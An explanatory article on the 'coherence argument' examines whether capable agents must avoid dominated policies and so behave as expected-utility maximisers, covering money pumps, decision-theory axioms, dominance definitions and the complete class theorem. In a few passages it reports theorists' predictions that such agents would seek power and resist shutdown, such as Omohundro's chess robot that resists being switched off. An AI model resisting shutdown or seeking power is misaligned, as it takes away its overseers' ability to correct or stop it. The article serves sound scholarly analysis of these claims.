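# Dominated policies and advanced agency: must an effective agent avoid strictly dominated strategies?

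## The claim that capable agents avoid dominated policies

A policy specifies what an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, does in every situation it might reach, given what it has observed by then. A policy is dominated when another available policy does better by the agent's own standards, whatever the world turns out to be like. Many writers on artificial intelligence hold that a sufficiently capable system will not follow dominated policies. They infer that it will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of how much it values the possible results of its actions, weighted by their probability. They call this inference the coherence argument and have used it since about 2007 to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

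The usual illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays one penny to switch to pineapple. Before the slice arrives, she accepts a free switch to onion, and then another from onion to mushroom. She ends up with the mushroom slice she was originally going to get and one penny less.

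A preference is the agent's ranking of one thing above another, and the diner's preferences show in what she will swap for what. An outcome is whatever she ends up with that matters to her, here a slice and a sum of money. Her policy is to accept every swap that brings a topping she likes better. This policy is dominated because if she had refused all three swaps, she would have the same slice and still have the penny. A money pump is a series of choices like hers, in which each step is consistent with the agent's preferences but the agent ends up with something worse than it could have had.

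A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. No set of utilities fits the diner's preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion. With a consistent ranking, she might still have paid a penny for a topping she liked better, but she would not have paid to end up with the slice she started with. If she is never indifferent between two toppings, six consistent rankings are possible, and the example gives no reason to pick one over another. The example does assume that she values the penny but cares enough about toppings to spend it. Arbital lets the reader replace the penny with the time she wasted.

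An agent can behave as if it had utilities without ever computing them. In the same essay, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million to spend and cares only about the number of lives he saves. If no rearrangement of his spending would save more lives, then, leaving aside options too large for his budget, he will appear to have one fixed price for a life. For instance, he might have taken every option that cost less than $500,000 per life and refused every option that cost more. If he had paid $900,000 for a life in one ward while refusing to pay $100,000 for a life in another, he could have saved more people by moving the money. Robert's choices fit a fixed price even if he finds the idea of pricing a life repugnant and has never thought of a figure.

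### Expected utility and the four axioms

Most choices have uncertain results, and for these the theory needs probabilities as well as utilities. The philosopher Adam Bales, introduced the idea with a bet on a fair coin in Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*: heads wins £10, tails loses £4, and the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of pounds and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the coin's odds. For an act *a*,

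EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the states *s* (the ways the world might be), Cr(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to a state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Under their theorem, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy these axioms.

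Completeness requires that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent who is indifferent between the two will choose the egg if someone adds a dollar to it. An agent who still has no preference after the dollar is added was not indifferent, and so violates Completeness.

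The diner breaks the transitivity axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, must like the first at least as much as the third. For example, someone who ranks onion above pineapple and pineapple above mushroom must rank onion above mushroom.

Continuity concerns an option that lies between a better one and a worse one. Suppose a person prefers onion pizza to pineapple pizza, and pineapple pizza to going hungry. If her preferences satisfy continuity, she will trade a guaranteed slice of pineapple for a gamble between onion and going hungry when the risk of going hungry is small enough, and she will keep the pineapple when that risk is large enough. A person who refused the gamble at every risk above zero would violate the axiom.

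Independence requires an agent that prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. Many people violate this requirement in a pattern known as the Allais paradox. In Arbital's version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a 50% chance of getting nothing mixed into each option. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million), and the second requires 0.45 × U($5 million) > 0.5 × U($1 million). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × U($5 million) > U($1 million), which contradicts the first.

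Yudkowsky turns this pattern into a money pump as well. A switch, initially set to the $1 million option, determines which gamble the agent gets if a coin toss goes well. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option because it prefers the 45% chance. If the toss goes well, the agent faces the first pair, prefers the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. It loses one penny if the toss goes badly and two if it goes well, while leaving the switch alone would have cost nothing.

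### The argument in three steps

The pizza and the switch suggest a general pattern in which preferences that break the axioms expose an agent to needless loss. Thornley sets out the argument that writers on AI have built on this pattern:

1. There are theorems by which any agent that is not representable as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated policies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated policies.
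3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

The word "liable" is weaker than it may look. In a reply to a critic of his post, Thornley explained that he takes the first step to require only that, for each such agent, there is at least one situation in which it would follow a dominated policy. The agent might never encounter that situation. "Theorems" is a stronger word, since a theorem needs a proof, and Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his own examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist.

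Thornley notes that authors usually go beyond the third step and say that such agents will probably look goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down. Bales accordingly adds the premise that knowing an AI system will act as if it maximised expected utility helps people make useful predictions about its behaviour.

### Origins and challenges

Thornley traces the argument to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build self-improving software. In a September 2007 talk, Omohundro (2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*) explained why he had reworked the older theory of von Neumann and his successors, which began with axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. He said that an AI system that had developed in some complicated way might have no reason to obey those axioms. He thought it was a much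 stronger argument that a system would be worse off if it violated them.

He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do work) with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His example was a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so burns fuel driving in a circle. He said that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, by which he meant one that maximises expected utility. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper from the same year, gives the mathematics in an appendix.

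Omohundro also argued that a self-improving machine would look for its own vulnerabilities before anything had exploited them, and would rewrite itself to remove them. Evolution, by contrast, had left such a weakness in a bird he described, which mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours a day for a month. The bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers, so evolution had never removed the weakness. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture on his paper *The Basic AI Drives*, adds the condition that the repair must not take too many resources. Omohundro then argued that even a chess-playing robot, once powerful enough, would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

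In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Bales dates to 2015, Yudkowsky uses the driving example, with taxi fares of $50 a leg, to make a different prediction. He grants that perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent can do, but argues that people should not expect to be able to name in advance any large incoherence in a highly optimised agent. If a human can predict that an agent will waste $150 on taxis, then the agent, or whatever process shaped it, can probably find the mistake too, and has a reason to remove it. He lists ways this could fail, including mind designs that escape the pressure to remove such mistakes and some undiscovered alternative to expected utility that works better.

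Critics have objected to several steps in the argument. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, grants that agents who depart from expected utility are open to exploitation, but replies that this does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour is compatible with coherence, so coherence alone cannot make an agent goal-directed. Bales also lists a 2019 contribution by Ngo. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace kept the weaker conclusion that there is some pressure towards coherence, of unknown strength. Thornley denies the first step, arguing that none of the cited theorems has the content the argument needs. Bales directs much of his criticism at the second step, because he thinks the drawbacks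 of full immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits for an AI system.

### Four claims about dominated policies

People who disagree about the coherence argument are sometimes discussing different claims. One is the normative claim that it is irrational to follow a dominated policy, which could be true even if every agent that ever existed followed one. Philosophers who write about money pumps mostly mean this claim. Thornley cites a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson that uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires all four axioms. Some textbooks make the requirement part of the definition of rationality. *Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a rational agent as one that obeys a list of axioms much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and readers may judge whether that matches the ordinary meaning of the word.

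The second step of the coherence argument is a prediction instead. It concerns what capable agents will in fact do, and its truth depends on how people build and train them and on what the agents then do to themselves. Yudkowsky is explicit that the prediction does not need the norm. Programmers who see their system pay for circular taxi rides will want to stop it, and a training process that rewards success will tend to weed the habit out, whether or not anybody calls the habit irrational. Nor does the norm deliver the prediction. AI Impacts lists what would have to hold before the threat of loss changed an agent from within:

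- The agent can detect the flaw in its preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- The agent treats the loss as a reason to change, and does not simply conclude that a chain of individually good trades must be good.
- The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

Another claim is that avoiding dominated policies is necessary for pursuing goals well. Omohundro (2007) said this explicitly in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* in October 2007, where he argued that the theorem shows that "a certain form of reasoning is necessary in order to be an effective agent". If this is right, the prediction that capable agents avoid dominated policies follows for every effective agent. The prediction could also come true if the claim is wrong, for instance if dominated policies did little harm but were so easy to train away that developers always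 did so. Much depends on the range of situations considered. An agent that would lose a penny to an improbable sequence of pizza offers has a flaw in its preferences, but it may still run a hospital very well if nobody makes those offers.

An agent can avoid dominated policies without being advanced. The three steps support only the claim that capable agents avoid dominated policies, not the converse. For example, a vending machine that ranked mushroom first and refused every swap would keep both its slice and its penny, but it could be programmed in a few lines of code.

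## What it means for one policy to dominate another

Whether a policy is dominated depends on what else the agent could have done and on what might have happened, so a definition has to start from the agent's whole decision problem. In a sequential decision problem, the agent picks an action at each choice point. Chance events outside the agent's control, such as a coin toss, may occur between choice points, and the agent observes some of what happens. Each complete course of events ends in an outcome. Theorists usually draw such a problem as a tree that branches at every choice and every chance event.

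The history at a choice point is everything the agent has done and observed by then. A policy assigns an action to each history, including histories that may never come about. For example, the pizza diner's policy covers what she would do if the waiter offered to swap her pineapple for onion, even on a night when he offers nothing. If she cannot tell two situations apart, they share a history, so her policy assigns the same action to both. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, uses the standard term "information set" for a group of indistinguishable situations.

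A policy and a state together determine what happens, apart from any chance events that the description of the state leaves out. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, therefore treats a strategy as a map from each way the world might be to what the agent gains. If there are *n* states, a policy π has *n* values:

v(π) = (v(π, *s*₁), v(π, *s*₂), …, v(π, *s*ₙ))

Here v(π, *s*) is the agent's utility for what happens if it follows π in state *s*, averaged over any remaining chance events. Giving each policy a row of these values, one per state, turns the tree into a table, which can be very long. An agent that will receive ten yes-or-no offers has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies even if it ignores everything it observes. Ganzfried warns that converting a tree to a table can make a game exponentially larger.

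### Strict and weak dominance

A policy π′ strictly dominates π if it does better in every state:

v(π′, *s*) > v(π, *s*) for every state *s*.

It weakly dominates π if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one:

v(π′, *s*) ≥ v(π, *s*) for every state *s*, with > for at least one.

"Dominated" on its own can mean either weakly or strictly dominated. Jaffray uses it for the weak relation, while Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, use it for the strict one.

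The difference between strict and weak dominance matters for money pumps, because a loss in only some states is not enough to make a policy strictly dominated. If the waiter is certain to make his three offers, a diner who accepts them all is a penny worse off in every state than if she had refused, so her policy is strictly dominated. Suppose instead that he makes the offers only when the kitchen is quiet. On busy nights, the diner gets the same slice at the same price whether her policy is to accept every offer or refuse every offer. Accepting everything is then only weakly dominated, and a diner who is certain that the kitchen will be busy expects to lose nothing by it. Ganzfried describes a game with this structure, in which one player's bad action does not lower her payoff if the other player never gives her the chance to take it.

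Writers do not always distinguish strict from weak dominance. Arbital's essay on coherent decisions describes Alice, a trader who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Yudkowsky calls her strategy "strictly dominated across all categories of fruit". But she has lost apples and has the same number of oranges, so the dominance is weak if we compare each fruit separately.

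"Strictly" is correct if one compares whole baskets. The example involves no uncertainty, so it has only one state, and if Alice values apples at all, she does worse there than if she had made no trades. The numbers 5 and 1 are amounts of two goods, not utilities in different states like the entries in the lists defined above. Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, give the usual rule for comparing options on several criteria, weak dominance, under which an option is dominated if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

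### Dominance by a mixed policy

An agent may also pick its policy at random. Suppose it has three policies, A, B and C, and there are two states.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A or B, on the toss of a fair coin | 2 | 2 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, because A does worse than C in state 2 and B does worse in state 1. But the agent could toss a fair coin before it starts and follow A on heads and B on tails. Its expected utility would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 in state 1, and the same in state 2, so this mixed policy strictly dominates C. A biased coin can also work. If the agent follows A with probability *p*, its expected utility is 4*p* in state 1 and 4 − 4*p* in state 2, and both are above 1 whenever *p* is between 1/4 and 3/4. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) contains a similar example, in which neither of two strategies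 strictly dominates a third but an equal mixture of them does.

The 2 in the last row is an average. An agent that tosses the coin will get either 4 or 0, and if it gets 0, it would have done better with C. So dominance by a mixed policy does not guarantee a better result. It gives the agent a reason to drop C only if the agent values a gamble at the average utility of its results, and that assumption is already part of the coherence argument's conclusion.

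Dominance by a single policy requires much less of the agent. If each policy leads to a definite outcome in each state, the agent only has to rank the outcomes it could get in that state. Kokkala and colleagues study players who cannot compare every pair of outcomes. They argue that it is unreasonable to assume such players have preferences over lotteries, so they count a strategy as dominated only when a single other strategy does better in every case the player considers possible.

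A mixture can also be dominated when none of the policies in it is. In Echenique and Friedenberg's example, policies A and B are worth (4, 0) and (0, 4), as above, but the safe policy is worth (2.1, 2.1). Tossing a fair coin between A and B is worth (2, 2), so the safe policy strictly dominates the coin toss, though it dominates neither A nor B. Any other mixture that gives both A and B some chance is also strictly dominated, though not always by the safe policy. For example, following A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 is worth (3.6, 0.4), so the safe policy doesn't dominate it, because the mixture does better in state 1. But moving a small probability ε from each of A and B to the safe policy raises the mixture's worth by 2 × 2.1ε − 4ε = 0.2ε in either state.

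This makes it hard to judge an agent by its behaviour. An observer who sees the agent follow A cannot tell whether it chose A outright, which is undominated, or tossed a coin between A and B, which is dominated. Echenique and Friedenberg give this as one reason for studying mixed strategies separately.

### Why dominance applies to whole policies

Two choices that each look reasonable can together guarantee a loss. Suppose a grain dealer does not know whether the price of wheat will fall (state 1) or rise (state 2). In the morning, after reading one newspaper, she can sign a contract that loses her 3 if the price falls and gains her 1 if it rises. In the afternoon, after reading a second newspaper that will print the same story in either state, she can sign another contract that gains her 1 if the price falls and loses her 3 if it rises.

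| Policy | Price falls | Price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both contracts | 0 | 0 |
| Sign only in the morning | −3 | +1 |
| Sign only in the afternoon | +1 | −3 |
| Sign both contracts | −2 | −2 |

Signing only in the morning and signing only in the afternoon are both undominated, because the first gains more than any other policy if the price rises, and the second gains more than any other policy if it falls. But a dealer who signs both contracts loses 2 in either state, so refusing both strictly dominates signing both.

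If the dealer maximises expected utility and considers the morning contract by itself, she will sign it only if she thinks the probability of a rise is at least 3/4. She will sign the afternoon contract only if she thinks that probability is at most 1/4. To sign both, she has to change her mind during the day, but the second newspaper gives her no reason to, because it would have printed the same story anyway.

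Signing both contracts can make sense if the second newspaper is informative. Suppose it prints either good or bad news about wheat prices and is usually but not always right. The dealer signs the morning contract, then signs the afternoon contract only if the news is bad. She locks in a loss of 2 when the news is bad, but her policy is undominated. Any policy that gains as much as hers when good news is followed by a rise must sign in the morning and refuse the afternoon contract after good news. The only other policy that does this never signs in the afternoon, and it loses 3 instead of 2 when bad news is followed by a fall. An observer who watched the dealer only on a day with bad news would see the same two signatures and the same loss as before, and couldn't tell whether her policy was dominated without knowing what she would have done on other days.

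An agent can also follow a dominated strategy even if it checks each choice separately. Jaffray considered a decision maker who takes only actions that belong to at least one undominated strategy. This person will never pay a fee just to return to an earlier position, which is what Jaffray means by a money pump, and will never pay to avoid information. Yet in one of his examples the person still follows a dominated strategy. Depending on what happens, the person chooses either between *d*₁ and *d*₂ or between *d*₃ and *d*₄. One undominated strategy combines *d*₁ with *d*₄, and another combines *d*₂ with *d*₃, so all four actions are allowed. The person ends up combining *d*₁ with *d*₃, but combining *d*₂ with *d*₄ dominates this strategy.

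### What the verdict depends on

The same policy can be dominated under one description of a problem and undominated under another, for example because the descriptions differ on which policies are available. In the example with A, B and C, policy C is undominated for an agent that cannot randomise. It can also be unclear whether a policy counts as available. A policy of perfect chess can be defined as a list with one move for every position, but no player can work it out. Jaffray adds that at any choice point a person can carry out only the first step of a plan and has to leave the rest to her future selves. He therefore distinguishes strategies that are feasible in the tree from those available to someone who foresees what she will later choose.

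Whether a policy is strictly dominated also depends on which states are listed. Adding a state can stop a policy from being strictly dominated but can never make it so, because a rival must then do better in one more state. Kokkala and colleagues make this point about a player who comes to think that more of an opponent's strategies are possible. Adding a state can, however, make a policy weakly dominated. This happens if two policies tie in every existing state and one does worse in the new state.

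Echenique and Friedenberg's full example has three states, which are the possible moves of another player. In the third state, A and B are each worth 4 and the safe policy is still worth 2.1. The coin toss between A and B is then worth (2, 2, 4), and nothing strictly dominates it. The third state, however, is a move that would be strictly dominated for the other player. If the agent trusts the other player to avoid such moves, it can rule out that state, and the safe policy then strictly dominates the coin toss. Otherwise, the coin toss stays undominated.

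Dominance also depends on whether one treats a chance event as part of the state or averages over it. In one of Ganzfried's games, a player chooses between a risky action that yields −100 or +100, depending on a fair coin, and a safe action that yields −50 either way. Neither action dominates the other if each result of the coin is a separate state, but if one averages over the coin, the risky action is worth 0 and strictly dominates the safe one. Likewise, if one averages over a known 10% chance that the kitchen is quiet, the diner who would accept every swap is again following a strictly dominated policy.

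The values in the lists are the agent's own, so accepting all three offers need not be dominated for a diner who enjoys swapping slices, because she gets something for her penny. An agent has a preferential gap when it has no preference between two outcomes and still has none after one of them is slightly improved. Such an agent may be unable to rank two policies in a given state.

### States that depend on the choice

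Reasoning by dominance can go wrong if the agent's choice affects which state comes about. A student might reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would rather have had the evening off. If passing and failing were the states, not studying would dominate studying, but she has ignored that studying makes her more likely to pass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rules out such mistakes by requiring the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts.

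Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969, shows that independence can mean more than one thing. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is not, so it strictly dominates taking only the opaque box.

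Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever the agent chooses, agents who take one box receive $990,000 on average and agents who take both receive $11,000. The choice cannot cause the million to appear or disappear, so the states are causally independent of it, but they are probabilistically dependent on it because an agent who takes one box is much more likely to find the million.

The dominance also disappears if the states are instead that the predictor is right and that it is wrong. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 in the first state and nothing in the second, while taking both is worth $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, so neither dominates the other. And if the predictor works by examining the agent's policy, that policy helps determine what is in the box, so the contents of the box are not a state in the sense that dominance over policies requires.

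Philosophers disagree about which kind of independence matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains the disagreement with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The players are isolated twins who are likely to act alike, so if one cooperates, the other probably does too. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected utility when it is calculated from these conditional probabilities. But neither twin can influence the other, so causal decision theory, which counts only what an act can bring about, favours not cooperating. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, defends dominance reasoning and treats Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which uses conditional probabilities.

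Some philosophers defend taking both boxes without relying on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument is false, and they defend taking both boxes with a different principle about guidance and getting the most actual value. It is therefore disputed whether a capable agent in Newcomb's problem would avoid the dominated option. The dispute does not arise for the diner or the grain dealer, whose choices neither affect the state nor give any evidence about it.

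### Stochastic dominance

Comparing policies state by state requires no probabilities for the states. Stochastic dominance does require them, because it compares policies by their chances of reaching each level of payoff, regardless of the state in which the payoff comes. A policy π′ stochastically dominates π if

P(π′ yields at least *x*) ≥ P(π yields at least *x*) for every payoff *x*, with > for at least one.

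*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) illustrates this with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Each ticket pays more than the other on one outcome, so neither dominates state by state. But the Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, because both offer a 50% chance of at least $1 and only the Tails ticket offers any chance of $2.

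Tarsney also argues for a connection between the two kinds of dominance. Since heads and tails are equally likely, changing the Heads ticket to pay its $1 on tails would leave its chances the same. The changed ticket would be worth (0, 1), and the Tails ticket, at (0, 2), weakly dominates it. So anyone who rejects options that are dominated state by state, and doesn't care which state a payoff arrives in, should reject the original Heads ticket too. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory in philosophy or economics that permits stochastically dominated choices.

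An agent can choose the Heads ticket without following a dominated policy in the state-by-state sense. An agent that valued each dollar equally would be right to choose it if the probability of heads were above 2/3, and comparing payoffs state by state cannot show whether the agent has the right probability for the coin. The stochastic test detects this mistake but still allows different attitudes to risk. For example, it does not require an agent who cares only about saving lives to prefer a 50% chance of saving three people to the certainty of saving one.

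### Non-dominated policies in reinforcement learning

"Non-dominated" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn which actions earn the most reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent is always in one of several situations. Each action moves the agent to another situation with known probabilities, and a reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each pair of situation and action. Researchers call these situations "states", but they are not states in the sense of ways the world might be.

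A designer may be unable to specify the reward function exactly. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy non-dominated if it is optimal for at least one of the reward functions that the designer has not ruled out. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, write this as a formula. Let *f* be a list of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less, so that *r* · *f* is the total reward the policy earns under reward function *r*. A policy *g* is non-dominated if

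there is an admissible *r* such that *r* · *g* > *r* · *f* for every other policy *f*.

Designers use these policies to find one that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best policy across all admissible reward functions.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar definition to visit distributions, which record how much time a policy spends in each situation, again with later steps counting for less. A visit distribution is non-dominated if it is strictly better than every other for some reward function and some discount rate, the rate at which later rewards lose weight. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in situation X can stay there, move to situation Y and stay, or alternate between the two. No reward function makes alternating strictly best, because the agent can do at least as well by staying in whichever situation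 has the higher reward.

This is far from dominance as defined above. Let *x* and *y* be the rewards in the two situations, and let each step count half as much as the one before. Staying in X earns 2*x*, moving to Y and staying there earns *x* + *y*, and alternating earns (4/3)*x* + (2/3)*y*. Alternating therefore always earns exactly what the agent would expect if it stayed in X with probability 1/3 and moved to Y for good with probability 2/3, and no policy beats it for every reward function. Turner and colleagues nevertheless class it as dominated, because it is never the only best policy. If every reward function is admissible, no policy can beat another for all of them, since changing the sign of every reward would reverse the comparison.

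More importantly, the coherence argument holds the agent's preferences fixed and compares policies across possible states of the world, while Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and compare policies across goals. A policy of going straight to shutdown can be non-dominated in their sense, because it is the best policy for an agent rewarded only for being shut down. For an agent that wants to win chess games, the same policy could be strictly dominated. The two approaches are still formally similar, since the reinforcement-learning definition depends on whether a policy is best for some reward function, while the theorems behind the coherence argument concern whether an undominated policy is best for some prior, meaning the probabilities an agent gives to the states before observing anything.

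## What the theorems say about undominated policies and expected utility

The first step of the coherence argument needs a theorem that connects dominated policies with expected utility. Such a theorem exists for agents that already have utilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proved it in the 1940s for rules that turn data into decisions, and statisticians call it the complete class theorem. The economist David Pearce proved a version for games in 1984, which game theorists call Pearce's lemma.

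With finitely many policies to choose or mix from, and finitely many states, the result has a strict and a weak version:

- Strict version: if no policy, mixed or unmixed, strictly dominates π, then π has the highest expected utility for at least one prior.
- Weak version: if no policy, mixed or unmixed, weakly dominates π, then π has the highest expected utility for at least one prior that gives every state a positive probability.

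The converse of each version is also true.

### The separating line

Suppose an agent has three policies, worth (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3) in two states. We can plot each policy as a point, with utility in state 1 on the horizontal axis and utility in state 2 on the vertical. Mixing two policies gives a point on the segment between them, so the mixtures of all three fill a triangle. A policy that strictly dominated the third would lie above and to the right of (3, 3), and the triangle has no points there.

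A region is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The triangle is convex, and so is the region above and to the right of (3, 3). A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. Here the line has to pass through (3, 3), so for some numbers *p* and *q* its equation is

*px* + *qy* = 3*p* + 3*q*

with the triangle on the side where *px* + *qy* is no larger than it is at (3, 3). Neither *p* nor *q* can be negative. If *p* were, then going far enough to the right would bring *px* + *qy* down again, and the region of better points would cross the line. Dividing both numbers by their sum makes them add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of the two states. Then *px* + *qy* is expected utility, and nothing in the triangle has more of it than the safe policy. The argument is the same for three states, with a plane in place of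 the line, and for any larger finite number.

In this example, if state 1 has probability *p*, the three policies have expected utilities of 4*p*, 4 − 4*p* and 3. The safe policy is optimal when neither of the others exceeds 3, so *p* must be between 1/4 and 3/4. A range of priors works because (3, 3) is a corner of the triangle and the line can pivot around it. If the safe policy were worth (2, 2), it would be optimal only at *p* = 1/2, where all three policies would tie. If it were worth (1, 1), *p* would have to be both at most 1/4 and at least 3/4, so no prior would make it optimal. The (1, 1) policy is policy C from the earlier example, which a coin toss between the other two strictly dominates.

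The converse of the strict version is easier to prove. If a mixed policy strictly dominated π, it would have a higher expected utility than π for every prior. A mixture's expected utility is an average over the policies in it, so for each prior, at least one of those policies would also have a higher expected utility than π. Therefore π would not be optimal for any prior.

A policy π that is optimal for no prior is also strictly dominated by one that is optimal for some prior. One such policy is the mixed policy whose minimum advantage over π across all states is as large as possible. Nothing strictly dominates this mixture, because anything that did would have a larger minimum advantage over π. By the strict version of the theorem, the mixture is therefore optimal for some prior. The complete class theorem gets its name from this result, since a class of policies is complete if, for every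 policy outside it, it contains a better one. Arbital's essay gives the theorem in this form: any rule for acting on observations either corresponds to Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly dominated by a Bayesian strategy.

### Zero probabilities and weak dominance

An agent can maximise expected utility and still follow a weakly dominated policy. Suppose policy A is worth 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while policy B is worth 4 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. B weakly dominates A, but not strictly, because the two are equal in state 1. An agent certain of state 1 expects 4 from each, so A is optimal under its prior. If the agent gave state 2 any positive probability, it would choose B.

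The same division appears in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), which derives expected utility from a list of axioms. Suppose an act yields outcome *y* in state *s*, and someone replaces *y* with a better outcome *x*, leaving every other state alone. The act's expected utility changes by

P(*s*) × [U(*x*) − U(*y*)]

This is never negative, so under any prior the agent likes the improved act at least as much as the original. It is positive only if P(*s*) is positive, so an agent that strictly prefers every such improvement must give every state a positive probability.

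The weak version also depends more on there being finitely many policies. In the triangle, the policy worth (4, 0) is the best one in state 1, so it is optimal for an agent that is certain of state 1. It remains optimal for any *p* down to 3/4, because the line can tilt around the corner before it cuts into the triangle. Suppose instead that the available policies fill a quarter of a disc, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the ends of the arc. Nothing weakly dominates (1, 0), since no other policy yields 1 in state 1. But the arc curves away from (1, 0) smoothly, so the line cannot tilt without cutting into the disc, and an agent that gives state 2 any probability does better a little further along the arc.

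Informal statements often confuse the strict and weak versions of the theorem. Thornley calls a policy "strictly dominated" if another policy does better in some circumstances and never does worse, which is weak dominance as defined here. He correctly pairs this condition with a prior that gives every set of circumstances a positive probability. But a reader who took "strictly" literally would get a false theorem, because (4, 2) does not strictly dominate (4, 0) but has higher expected utility under every such prior.

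### Policies that respond to observations

The theorem also covers sequential problems, since a whole policy is one row in a table no matter how many choices it contains. Suppose the grain dealer signs the morning contract, then signs the afternoon one only if her second newspaper prints bad news about wheat prices. There are now four states, one for each combination of news and price. Nothing dominates her policy, so it must maximize expected utility under some prior.

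For instance, she might assign 80% to good news followed by a rise, 16% to bad news followed by a fall, and 2% to each of the other two combinations. The morning contract has an expected value of 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 3 = 0.28, so she signs it. After bad news, the probability of a fall is 16/18, or about 89%, so the afternoon contract is worth about 0.56. After good news, the probability of a fall is only about 2%, so she refuses it.

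Under a policy that maximizes her expected utility, the dealer does what she would choose after updating her probabilities by Bayes' rule, even though nobody told her to update. This holds at least after any observation to which her prior gives a positive probability. The policy's expected utility is the sum of one part for bad news and one for good news, and she can maximize each part separately. Within the bad-news part, the probabilities of a fall and a rise matter only through their ratio, 16 to 2, which is also their ratio once she has seen bad news.

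### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof requires a numerical utility for every outcome, and the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose one policy yields the best outcome in the first of two states and the worst in the second, another does the reverse, and a third yields a middling outcome in both. If the best outcome has a utility of 4, the middling one 1 and the worst 0, a coin toss between the first two policies has an expected utility of 2 in each state, so it strictly dominates the third. If the middling outcome has a utility of 3 instead, the agent still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but nothing dominates the third policy.

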